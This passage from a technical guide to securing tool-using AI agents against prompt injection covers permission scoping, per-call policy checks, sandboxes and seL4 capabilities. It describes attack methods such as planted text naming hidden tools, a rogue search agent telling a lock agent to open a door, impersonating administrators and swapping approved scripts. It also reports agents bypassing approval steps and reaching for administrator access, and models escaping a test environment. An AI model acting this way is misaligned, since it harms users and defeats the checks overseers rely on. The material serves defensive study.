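The next option is to limit the reader's output to fixed fields, such as numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three tasks. In the shopping task, the reader scored each product review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supported the product and for its relevance. The actor saw only the median scores and the number of reviews. In the calendar task, the reader turned the other person's emails into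 a list of standard time slots. No attack succeeded in either task, compared with 31.7% and 63% against undefended agents, and the share of completed tasks hardly changed.

The information needed to fix bugs was harder to fit into fields. When the reader could return only the type of bug, the file's number in a list, and line numbers, the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45%. Jacob and colleagues also had to do considerable testing to find a set of fields that worked.

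Both research teams tested bug fixing with GPT-5.2, and their results give a rough idea of the trade-off. The teams used different subsets of the same benchmark, so each row should be compared with its own undefended agent.

| What the actor gets from the reader | Bugs fixed | Bugs fixed by the undefended agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Hu and colleagues) | 0% | 61.2% | 0% |
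| Fixed fields (Jacob and colleagues) | 45.0% | 68.3% | 0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters (Hu and colleagues) | 62.5% | 61.2% | 0%; 4.7% with adapted attacks |

Fixed fields stop an attacker from sending commands to the actor, but the attacker can still send false information. A fake review can still receive a score of 10, and a bug report can point to the wrong file. Taking the median score limits the effect of one fake review, but not of a hundred. Similarly, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest using a separate reader for each document. If an assistant has to find this month's invoices among many files, each reader answers only whether its own file is one. A malicious file can still be wrongly included in the list, but it can't change the answer for any other file.

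*Trident* quantifies how much control fixed fields leave to an attacker. Its monitor counts the bits that reach the planning model, both through answers about untrusted data and through signals such as a failed query. If answers are limited to β bits and signals to σ bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action, with everything else held constant. Ten yes-or-no answers carry 10 bits, so they allow at most 1,024 courses of action. A hint of 100 characters from a normal keyboard can carry more than 600 bits, which makes the bound too loose to be useful in practice. The bound also doesn't measure harm, since one of two possible actions may be to pay the wrong person. On 45 tasks that required reading untrusted content, Trident completed between 54% and 74% under attack, depending on the model.

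Free text is the easiest option to build but the hardest to defend. A structured format counts as free text if it has open fields, such as the body summary in Cheng and Tsao's design. Their figures suggest that this option can work well against attacks that were not designed for it. It is a reasonable choice when the acting agent can do little harm, or when a person reads each message before that agent does.

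It is sensible to start with no return channel and add only what the job turns out to need. In the office assistant, the mail reader could return an order number and one of four request types (refund, address change, delivery question or other). The reply agent would look up everything else in the company's records. It should take the sender's address from the mail server, not from the mail reader, and check that the order belongs to that sender, because a stranger can write anyone's order number in an email. If the requests arrive through a web form with separate fields, the company may not need a model to read them.

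### When one agent is enough

An agent needs splitting only if it both reads untrusted text and can take consequential actions. An agent that sends staff reminders from an internal rota, for example, doesn't need splitting because it acts only on trusted records.

A single agent can also do both jobs in sequence if the system removes every tool an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted content, and doesn't restore any of them while that content is in the prompt. Dongol proved that this is enough under certain conditions. The proof compares the agent with a hypothetical one that follows the same plan but never obeys injected text. The real agent counts as secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the hypothetical one wouldn't.

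In one of Dongol's examples, the agent loses its sending tool only after it has read an email and then a secret. An instruction injected through the email can make the agent send the secret before the tool is removed. Removing the tool between the two readings is still too late if the agent already has private data in memory from an earlier session. Only removing it before the agent opens the email prevents both leaks.

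The proof applies to agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted, and it assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call. It covers leaks, but not other damage such as deleted files, and it excludes attackers who can learn from the timing of messages. It also doesn't account for the effect on the user. An assistant that has to answer the email it has just read would lose the tool it needs, so that job needs a separate reader or a person's approval.

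Two tools can be enough for an agent to leak private data. In Dongol's simplest example, an agent that holds a private account number is secure if it can only read the inbox or only fetch web pages, but with both tools it can be made to send the number to an attacker. LangChain's advice to use a single agent when there are only a few tools is reasonable for performance, but it can leave this risk in place.

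## Granting each role only what its task needs

However a designer splits a job, some agents must be able to act. A reply agent has to send mail and a payment agent has to move money, and an attacker who hijacks either one can do whatever its permissions allow. "May use the payment tool" is a loose permission because it allows payments of any amount to anyone. A designer can tighten it considerably without taking the tool away.

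### Five levels of access

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, apply least privilege at five levels. For an agent that answers customers' questions about deliveries, the limits might look like this (an invented example):

| Level | What the limit decides | Delivery agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent can see | Order lookup and sending mail, but no refunds |
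| Step | Whether the current step needs the tool | No sending until it has looked up the order |
| Arguments | Which values a call may contain | Mail goes only to the customer who placed the order |
| Data | How much of a result comes back | Delivery date and status, without payment details |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent may receive | A translation agent gets the draft reply and no tools |

Something outside the model has to refuse calls to tools that an agent isn't permitted to use, because leaving a tool out of the prompt doesn't block its use. Planted text can name a tool that the harness never showed the model, and if the harness still runs the call, hiding the tool has achieved little.

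Limiting only which tools a role can use is also crude. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tested a filter that had a model choose the tools for each task in advance. With this filter, the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks and more attacks succeeded than with rules that also restricted each tool's arguments. The filter could only block a tool, which broke the tasks that needed it, or allow it with any arguments, which let attackers use it too.

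Developers may have to add argument checks themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they had built-in ways to limit an agent's tools but did not authorise each call by default.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose host program sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available, so text planted there can't raise the ceiling. When the orchestrator creates a sub-agent, its request specifies the role, the subtask and the permissions to hand over. The sub-agent can receive only permissions within the ceiling.

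### Paying one bill

An agent acts for a particular user, in a particular role, on a particular task, and each of these should limit it. Its effective authority should be the intersection of the three, meaning only the calls that all of them allow:

effective authority = user's rights ∩ role's entitlements ∩ task's needs

Each set contains complete calls, arguments included, so paying a supplier $180 and paying the same supplier $1,800 are different members.

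Suppose a clerk asks the office assistant to pay this month's bill from City Power, up to $200:

| | Payee | Maximum per payment | Number of payments | Can add suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's rights | Any registered supplier | $5,000 | No limit | Yes |
| Payment agent's role | Any registered supplier | $1,000 | No limit | No |
| This task | City Power | $200 | One | No |
| Effective authority | City Power | $200 | One | No |

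If the bill is for $180, the most an attacker can do through this permission is make the company overpay its real electricity supplier by $20. The limit on the number of payments matters as much as the limit on the amount, because without it a hijacked agent could pay $200 repeatedly. The account number also has to come from the company's supplier records. If the agent takes it from the bill, anyone who can send a convincing bill can choose who gets paid.

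The user's rights are easy to forget because the agent usually logs in with its own credentials. Surapani and colleagues point out that an operator may give an agent tools that a given user has no right to use. If an intern without payment rights made the same request, the intersection would be empty, even though the agent has the payment tool. The same rule would stop the insider who asked a patching agent to clean up the firewall logs. To apply it, the system must know who made the original request. *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, therefore recommends checking every tool call against a policy, using both the agent's identity and the context of the user who started the work.

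Even when a role has a cap, each task needs its own limit. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an administrator who caps an agent's spending at $500 per transaction. A user who asks the agent to pay $100 has not authorised it to pay $499.

Because an intersection can only remove calls, one limit can still block a call that another allows by mistake. If the system wrongly concludes that the City Power task needs $3,000, the role's $1,000 limit still applies. But if the task limit is too low, the other limits can't raise it, and the payment fails or a person has to step in.

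### Fixed and per-task permissions

A role's permissions can stay the same for months. A developer writes them once, a colleague can review them, and nothing an agent reads during a task changes them. Their weakness is that they must cover every task the role might receive. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies usually give an agent all of its role's credentials at the start and leave them in place for every task. He proposes keeping the role's permissions as an upper limit, having a classifier narrow them for the task at hand, and banning certain combinations of permissions.

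Permissions derived for each task can be much narrower, but whatever derives them may get them wrong. For some tasks, such as the caterer's emailed requests, the permissions needed also become clear only during the work. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent is at first allowed only to find an email from Alice, but the to-do list in that email requires three more tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) says that useful agents need authority that can change. This creates a dilemma, because attackers also want to change that authority, and their requests arrive in the same emails as legitimate ones.

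Per-task permissions add less when an agent's role is already narrow. A general assistant may use forty tools overall but only three for any one task, so limiting it to the right three removes a lot of authority. A payment agent that pays only registered suppliers needs the same function every time, so its per-task permissions only have to specify a payee and an amount. Ordinary code can often take these from a form or an approved invoice. Splitting a job into narrow roles therefore leaves less of the harder work of deriving permissions for each task.

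### Four ways to derive them

Researchers have built systems that derive permissions at different levels, from whole tools down to exact calls.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) treats giving an agent too few permissions as a failure, as well as giving it too many. According to Surapani and colleagues, the system reconstructs and verifies what an agent's tools do before the agent runs. During the task, it filters the tools available at each step and validates the calls. Its designers evaluated it on AgentDojo's attacks. This kind of filtering does not limit which values a permitted call may contain.

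*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permissions that online services already define. Under OAuth, the standard way to let an app into an account without sharing the password, a service groups its functions into bundles called scopes. The agent submits a plan, and a solver finds the least permissive set of scopes that covers it. The user then approves any scopes the agent doesn't already have, for one operation, for the session or permanently. A separate check refuses any call outside the approved scopes.

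Picking the tightest scope for each function separately can give a set that is too broad overall, because some functions are available through more than one branch of the permission hierarchy. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of 37 functions. MiniScope treats the choice of scopes as an optimisation problem. Each scope *v* has a cost and a variable *x*(*v*), which is 1 if the solver selects the scope and 0 if not. The solver minimises the total of cost(*v*) · *x*(*v*) while making sure the selected scopes cover every call in the plan. When Zhu and colleagues gave the same problem to language models, the proprietary ones found the best answer 70–83% of the time and the open ones 20–34%.

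A scope's weight is the number of functions it allows, so deleting a calendar counts the same as reading its settings, though a developer can substitute other weights. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also observes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set is unique. If two sets tie, the solver's choice may determine which private data the agent can see.

Zhu and colleagues examined the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested when users connected other services, and found six set-ups that requested more than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, requested scopes covering 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete data, although the interface offered only reading.

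MiniScope adds 1–6% to an agent's running time, but its main drawback is that it interrupts users. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm permissions for 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how often attacks or legitimate tasks succeeded. They expect legitimate tasks to run normally once the user has approved the scopes, and they acknowledge that an attacker can still change a call's arguments within an approved scope.

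Progent also limits the arguments of tool calls. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules such as "allow a Slack message only to Alice". Ordinary code then checks each call against the rules and blocks anything that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. A solver checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones blocked. If they don't, the change takes effect at once. If they do, it needs approval, so a hijacked model can propose a dangerous rule but can't put it into effect silently.

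With gpt-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that benign task success stayed about the same, with a marginal drop for some models. To simulate a careless user, they automatically approved every request for more permissions, so the approval step did not contribute to the low rates. Rules written from the user's request alone, with no later updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion of permissions, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

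Progent lets an organisation set general rules that apply to all tasks. A call that a general rule allows skips the task's own rules, so an agent's permissions aren't strictly the intersection of the two sets. In the AgentDojo test, the general rules allowed non-sensitive read-only tools everywhere, which helps an agent gather information but also lets it read things the task doesn't require. Shi and colleagues also tested a coordinator with six specialised sub-agents, and Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. They applied one shared set of rules to the whole team, so we can't tell from this result whether separate rules for each role would have done better.

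PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, authorises exact calls. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a user asks an agent to make a payment from an account at one bank, equal to a quarter of the balance at another. The paying bank receives the user's request directly and uses its own language model to work out what call to expect, with the amount written as the other bank's balance divided by four. The other bank signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, a payment of $100 to the right account goes through. A payment of $101, or of $100 to anyone else, triggers a question to the user.

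In tests built on AgentDojo, PAuth allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls altered to change amounts, swap tools or skip conditions. The researchers generated those calls to test the check itself, so the result is not an attack success rate like Progent's. The 100 tasks also had clear instructions. Sharma and colleagues assume an unambiguous request, and "do what Jane's email says" gives a bank very little to translate. Every service would also have to adopt the scheme and run its own language model. A company that controls both the payment agent and the payment system may achieve much the same with a simple form for the payee and amount.

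### An experiment that changed only the permissions

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, isolated the effect of permissions, which tests of a complete defence rarely do. He used AgentDojo's banking and Slack tests, which comprise 249 attack cases and 37 tasks without an attack. He ran each case and task three times in every configuration, with gpt-4o-mini as the agent's model. One version of the agent could call every function, while the other could call only those its current task needed, and seL4, a small operating-system kernel, blocked calls to the rest.

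Both versions used the same prompt, which described every function, including those the restricted agent couldn't call, so the model was equally easy to steer in both. Moving to the seL4 kernel had little effect by itself. When Alhindi ran ordinary AgentDojo without seL4, attacks succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 48% for the unrestricted agent on seL4.

| | Every function granted | Only the task's functions granted |
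|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 48% (358 of 747 runs) | 7% (52 of 747 runs) |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Benign task success | 68% | 58% |
| Successful attacks with the attacker's own code | 248 of 249 | 67 of 249 |

The fall from 48% to 7% is far too large to be chance, and it appeared in each of the three rounds. During the attacks, the restricted agent tried 2,095 times to call a function it didn't have. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded against the unrestricted agent, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a call to a function they needed. Another 90 failed without a refusal, for example because the model didn't follow the planted text that time, and 35 also succeeded against the restricted agent. Another 17 attacks succeeded only against the restricted agent, because the model's behaviour varies between runs.

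The effect on legitimate work is less certain. The success rate on benign tasks was ten percentage points lower with restricted permissions. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.267), as chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. But 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss of ten points or more, so Alhindi's summary that agents "still complete their tasks" is slightly too strong.

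Some of that loss may come from the experiment's design. Because the prompt described every function, the model sometimes tried to call one that the task didn't need, and the refused call could make the task fail. In practice, a developer would also remove the forbidden functions from the prompt. That might recover some of the lost tasks, but Alhindi didn't test this.

The last row of the table covers an attacker who controls the agent's code, for example through a malicious plug-in. Alhindi replaced the model with a script that did the user's task and then made every call the attack required. Of the 248 attacks that worked with full permissions, the restrictions blocked 181 (73%), and the other 67 succeeded.

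This harsher test also helps to interpret the 7%. In 67 of the 249 cases (27%), the functions the task needed were also enough for the attack. gpt-4o-mini carried out far fewer attacks than that because it often failed to follow the planted instructions through. A model that followed them more reliably could push attack success towards 27% with the same permissions.

### What the restrictions let through

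Every attack that succeeded against the restricted agent used only functions that the user's task needed. About half used the function for sending money, which the task needed to pay a bill. The attacker was able to change the recipient because permission to call the function doesn't restrict whom the agent may pay.

Limits on arguments can block attacks that misuse a function the agent is allowed to call. If the only permitted payee is City Power, a payment to the attacker fails even though the agent can call the payment function. Payee limits could have stopped at most about half of the attacks that remained, and the others would need limits on other functions. Alhindi suggests adding argument rules such as Progent's to his design.

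The permissions in the experiment were also a best case. Alhindi took them from AgentDojo's reference solutions, which list the functions that a correct run of each task uses. A developer who sets up a banking agent doesn't know in advance what users will request, so a fixed banking role would need every function that any of its tasks might use. Its attack success rate would probably lie between 7% and 48%, depending on how varied the role's tasks are, which is another reason to keep roles narrow.

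### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

A company could try to avoid some of this work by giving an agent both narrow and broad tools and trusting it to choose the narrow one. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (June 2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues tested whether agents choose the narrow one when nobody is attacking them. In one example, a user asks about a calendar entry, and the agent can use either a tool that reads only the calendar or one that searches the whole workspace, including email and files.

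The researchers built 544 such scenarios in eight fields, including databases, health care and government. Each gave the agent three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, and any of the six could complete the task. The lower-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary faults, such as a connection error. A run counted as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying every adequate lower-privilege one.

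Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

A connection error is no evidence that a job needs administrator rights, though the definition is strict, since a person might also try a different kind of tool after two similar ones have failed. The most common excesses were using administrator-level access and bypassing approval or validation steps, which are the powers a company would least want an agent to use because of a slow network.

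Yang and colleagues then tried to correct the behaviour by instructing agents, in the system prompt, to prefer tools with the fewest privileges and to retry at the same level before moving up. This helped, but less once the lower-privilege tools had started to fail. General safety training didn't reliably transfer to tool choice. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B refused far more harmful requests, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

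Training aimed at this problem worked better. The researchers showed models examples of choosing narrow tools, then rewarded them for finishing tasks without unnecessary privileges. The rate at which Qwen3-8B chose unnecessarily powerful tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general tests. Two smaller versions of Qwen3 ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. These are large improvements, but an agent that still makes this mistake in 19% to 40% of such cases can't be relied on to limit its own privileges.

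The same habit can weaken systems that derive permissions from an agent's plan. MiniScope computes the smallest set of permissions that the plan requires. If the plan calls for searching the whole workspace when a calendar lookup would do, that set will include permission to search the whole workspace. The user may notice this in the approval request, or may just click "allow". If the agent's role excludes workspace search, a plan that includes it won't run.

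## Enforcing the limits outside the model

Many developers rely on the model to stay within its permissions, describing its role in a prompt such as "you answer delivery questions and never issue refunds". NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses, reports in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* that such prompts are the most common defence it encounters.

### A role in a prompt is a request

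In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) measured how well models keep to a written role, using 200 tasks that tempted an agent to use another department's tools. In one, someone claiming to be the CFO demands an urgent refund from an analytics agent. With no guidance, three models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, the rate fell to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

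These figures partly reflect the set-up, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool on every task. In a follow-up, the models could skip the call when their permitted tools couldn't satisfy a request. Haiku then made no call 99% of the time, but Llama, which had looked safest in the first test, made no call only 13% of the time. A developer therefore can't predict from one test how well a model will keep to its role in another.

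In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, with a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Jing reports that the models permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations. This overstates the failure, because Jing counted requests for approval as permission, even though the prompt required them. Jing assumed that nobody was there to answer and that the agent would approve its own request. The models' inconsistency is more worrying. Jing gave each model the same case five times, at the setting that should make its output most repeatable, and the five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

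NVIDIA's testers got past limits set in prompts and past second models that judged the first model's actions. They claimed to be administrators, or built up to a forbidden request over many messages. They also asked for ordinary steps with a harmful side effect, such as installing a software package that ran their code.

A system's "trusted computing base" is the set of parts that must work correctly for its limits to hold. Christodorescu and colleagues object to including a model in that set because nobody can prove that it will always enforce a rule, and attackers can search for inputs that make it fail. Ordinary software can enforce the limits instead, at several places between the model and the outside world.

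### Tool registration

The first place to enforce limits is the list of tools that the platform will run for an agent. *Agentao* (2026), a design for an agent harness, separates registration, which determines what tools an agent can see and call, from authorization, which determines whether a particular call may go ahead.

Uppala built a proxy that sits between agents and their tool servers. Each agent carries a signed token containing its role, and the proxy shows the agent only the tools for that role. The proxy checks the role again when a call arrives, so a call to a hidden tool fails even if planted text names the tool. Forbidden calls necessarily fell to zero, because the models had no forbidden tools to choose from. The proxy typically took about 1.5 milliseconds to process a request for the tool list.

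The proxy has to trust whoever issues the tokens and whoever labels the tools. It fails if an attacker steals the signing key or registers a malicious tool under a harmless label. It also doesn't stop an agent from passing work to another agent with broader permissions.

Connecting a tool server can bring in more tools than the developer intended. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) therefore proposes checking the server's signature first, then permitting only a fixed list of its tools. The list prevents a supplier from expanding an agent's permissions just by adding a function to the server.

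### A policy check on each call

A registered tool still needs a policy check on the arguments of each call. Progent is one system that does this. It applies prohibitions before permissions, and when it blocks a call, it can return the reason so the agent can continue with the legitimate part of the task.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as a product page that persuades a shopping agent to choose that product over other valid options. Progent also doesn't check the text the agent writes to the user.

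The check is reliable only if a tool does what the call describes, which is a poor assumption for a shell. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script containing a command to commit code, then runs the script later. The policy check receives a request to run a script, which a rule against committing code doesn't match.

### SEAgent: labels and mandatory access control

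A check on a single call can also miss what led to it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SEAgent, which applies mandatory access control to agents. Under mandatory access control, a central policy decides what each program may do, and the programs can't change it.

SEAgent attaches labels to tools, agents and the databases that agents search:

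| Item | Labels |
|---|---|
| Tool | Target (local, external or physical); action (read, write or execute); sensitivity (low, moderate or high); whether its results are trusted; whether they are personal |
| Agent | Trusted or unfiltered |
| Database | Trusted or unfiltered; general or personal |

While the agents work, SEAgent records a graph of how information moves between them and their tools. Each rule specifies a path through this graph, the labels along it, and whether to allow the action, deny it or ask the user.

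In one test attack, a user installs a web-search agent from an outside supplier whose hidden prompt tells it to ask the household's smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent does, and it obeys. SEAgent blocks the unlocking call, even though the lock agent is trusted and has permission to make it. The path from search agent to lock agent to unlocking tool matches a rule that bars unfiltered agents from influencing sensitive tools.

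With four rules in place, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.1% to zero, and it was also zero on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on a different set of tasks, API-Bank, and found none in tasks that needed one or two tools and two in longer tasks (5.1%). Both occurred when the agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in practice, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also let text planted there influence the same tools.

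There is less evidence about teams of agents. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the lock defence in a case study. They switched off the policies when they measured how well teams completed legitimate tasks, so we don't know how often the rules would interrupt normal teamwork. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change that follows from unfiltered external content. If the inbox is labelled as unfiltered external content, an accounts team couldn't pay a genuine invoice that arrived by email.

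SEAgent relies on labels that a language model proposed and people then corrected. The labels don't change while the agents run, so a database keeps its original label even after someone poisons it. SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, whereas Progent blocks it. When a rule requires SEAgent to ask the user, the options include "always allow this pattern", so one careless click can create a permanent exception.

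### Separate credentials

A service can refuse an action even after every check on the agent's side has failed. If a mail-reading agent's token permits only reading, the mail server rejects any attempt to send, even if the harness allowed it. This works only if the agent can't use another agent's token.

Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own lasting identity, with a named owner, and granting extra permissions only for the duration of a task. It also recommends that every service check the agent's role on each call instead of assuming the orchestrator has already done so. If several agents share a secret, an organization can't easily withdraw it from just one of them.

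Separate credentials depend on the system that issues them and the service that checks them. They fail if an attacker copies a token and uses it elsewhere, because none of the limits around the agent apply there. NVIDIA's testers found tokens in code repositories, configuration files, command histories and environment variables. When they couldn't send a secret out over the network, they could often get the agent to reveal it in the chat.

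One remedy is to keep credentials away from where the agent runs code. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service that separates the harness from the code-running sandbox and keeps credentials out of the sandbox's reach. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes another arrangement, in which a firewall adds the credential to a request as it leaves the sandbox. Malicious code inside the sandbox can't copy the credential, but it may still be able to send requests that the firewall will authenticate, so the credential still needs narrow permissions.

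### A sandbox with network restrictions

A sandbox is an isolated environment for running code, such as a container or a virtual machine. It can restrict which files the code changes and which network addresses it contacts. Unlike a check on tool calls, it also limits what a script does once it is running.

NVIDIA recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those the agent's tasks require. Where companies had done this, the testers had to work through the agent itself, restarting sessions when it began to refuse. This made their attacks slower and less reliable.

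A sandbox's security depends on its isolation software, network controls and configuration. Even if the isolation holds, an attacker may send data to a permitted address, or get code executed without a command-line tool by writing to a file that another program later runs, such as a shell's start-up file. Enforcement components can also fail, as they did in the July 2026 evaluation incident that OpenAI disclosed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026).

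### The operating-system kernel

Programs go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and use the network, so a rule enforced there also applies to any script the agent starts. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that such a rule would be harder for a compromised agent to tamper with, because enforcement is isolated from the agent's process.

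Linux has tools for restricting access to files and other resources, but *ContractWarden* (2026) notes that they don't automatically express rules that depend on what the agent has done, such as cutting off the agent's network access after it reads a confidential file.

ActPlane can enforce a rule that an agent may not commit code until the tests have passed, whether the agent commits directly or through a script. A privileged program loads the main rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add rules but can't weaken the main ones. In tests on 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. It slowed agents by 1.9% and kernel compilation, a heavier job, by up to 8.4%.

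The kernel handles low-level operations, which often don't contain enough information to determine whether an action is right. It can block a connection to the payment service, but it can't readily check whether a payment is going to the correct supplier. A rule that blocks the usual Git program also doesn't stop a custom program that does the same thing. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 rules developers had written for coding agents in 64 projects. ActPlane's kernel checks could cover the types of rules that made up 45% of the total. Another 38% depended on file contents, and 17% on matters such as how the agent explained its reasoning.

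All of this relies on the kernel, so an attacker who compromises it can bypass the rules. Linux is too large for anyone to verify completely, which is one reason to consider a much smaller kernel.

### How seL4 enforces permissions

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code. It is the kernel on which Alhindi ran the restricted agents that cut attack success from 48% to 7%. His main example is a team that pays a company's suppliers.

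Each agent and each tool runs in its own protection domain, a program with separate memory and no initial access to any other domain. To call a tool, an agent must hold a capability for it, an unforgeable ticket of the kind Hardy proposed. The kernel keeps capabilities in memory that no program can access. The mail agent has no capability for the bank, so if it tries to make a payment because of an instruction in an email, the kernel refuses the call.

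A capability can cover one function instead of a whole tool. Alhindi split the bank tool into four functions, so the approval agent can approve payments and the payment agent can make them, but neither can do both.

The kernel also identifies the caller to the tool. Each capability can carry a number, called a badge, which the kernel delivers with the call and the caller can't change. If a hijacked payment agent claims to be the approval agent, the bank tool still identifies it by its badge. Two agents that pass work to each other use a pair of memory regions, and each agent can write only to its own, so the recipient can tell which agent wrote a message.

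An agent's credential doesn't show whose text influenced its request. If a false invoice misleads the approval agent, the bank still receives a real approval from the right agent.

Researchers have machine-checked proofs that seL4's code matches its specification and that a component can read or change only what its capabilities allow. The proofs apply only to particular configurations, assume that the hardware and start-up process work correctly, and do not cover information leaks through timing.

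Alhindi's prototype is a debug build on an emulated processor, a configuration the proofs don't cover. They don't cover its scheduler either, and the tool that sets up the protection domains isn't fully verified. The prototype's security also depends on the tool programs, the device drivers, the relay to the language model and the author of the permissions file. All permissions are fixed before the system starts, so the prototype suits a team with set roles better than an orchestrator that creates sub-agents as it goes.

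### Separating planning from execution

Separation of duties means that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. Jing's study applies this rule between an agent and the machine. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log afterwards. The gate is ordinary code with 17 rules. Jing cites a warning that agents can get around this separation by routing approvals through each other, which is a good reason not to use another agent as the gate.

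An approval covers the exact bytes of the file that will run and works only once. Otherwise an attacker could get a harmless script approved, then replace it. In an early version of the system, two of seven such replacements deleted a decoy file. After Jing made the executor check the file again before running it, none did.

The test had 313 cases:

- 54 legitimate operations;
- 74 openly dangerous ones;
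- 122 disguised dangerous commands;
- 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse approvals;
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file.

The attack success rates below cover 117 of the disguised commands. Jing excluded the other five because they could not have run under any design.

| Design | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% |
| All four roles, without a sandbox | 30.8% |
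| All four roles, with a sandbox | 7.7% |

The four roles alone still let 30.8% of the attacks through. Some used an unusual spelling of a file path, or changed files through Python instead of a shell command. The sandbox reduced the share that got through to 7.7%.

The complete system wrongly denied 6 of the 54 legitimate operations (11.1%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. The gate denied none of these operations. The sandbox blocked work that the gate had approved because the two had different lists of folders the agent could write to. A developer could avoid many of these denials by making the lists match.

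The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing then re-executed 94 of the disguised commands in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave usable results, 5 (7.6%) had an effect. The simulation gave a roughly correct total but did not identify which attacks would get through. It had also predicted five successes among the 94 commands, and none of them were the five that occurred. One of the real successes deleted a file outside the agent's workspace, on a different disk volume. The simulation missed this because it was built on the assumption that a sandbox that blocks writing to a file also blocks deleting it.

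Jing tested the design on one Windows computer and did not study several agents working together to get around it.

### A checklist from NVIDIA's red team

Over six months of testing, NVIDIA's team kept finding the same four failures in agents it could exploit. They translate into questions that a company can ask about each agent:

| Failure | Questions |
|---|---|
| Missing access control | Can people who aren't authorised users give the agent instructions? Can it do things for a user that the user isn't permitted to do? |
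| Tools that run arbitrary code | Can the agent run any command, install packages from any address or write to files that another program will execute? |
| Open network egress | Can code in the agent's environment connect to addresses its tasks don't need? |
| Exposed secrets | Can the agent read a long-lived password or token in its files, environment variables or prompt? |

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, a rule in the prompt doesn't fix the problem. NVIDIA puts access control first in its list of remedies, and its testers found that agents were much harder to attack when they ignored unauthorised users. It considers arbitrary code execution the risk with the greatest impact. The post doesn't report how many agents the team tested or how often each failure occurred, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is NVIDIA's own. The questions take little effort to answer and are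 best answered by running a script in the agent's environment, because a model that refuses to read a password file may still have access to it.

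## Passing work between agents without passing on an attacker's instructions

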